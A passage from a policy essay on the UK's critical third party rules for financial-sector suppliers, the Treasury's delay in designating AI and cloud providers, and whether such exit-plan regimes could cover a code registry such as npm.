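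The British rules for critical third parties took effect in January 2025. They apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates, which the Bank of England and two other regulators then oversee. A designated supplier has to test how it would cope with severe disruption, manage changes to its services carefully and prepare for the end of a contract. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any company, and urged it to designate the critical AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

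Neither regime could have kept Fable 5 running in June, because European and British regulators cannot release an American company from an American order. The exit plans are more useful because they reduce T whatever the cause of the withdrawal. But both regimes exist to protect the financial system, so they do not require a registry such as npm to have an exit plan. A law that made a code scan compulsory could also require the registry to have one, and to show once a year that it can run for several weeks without its main vendor.
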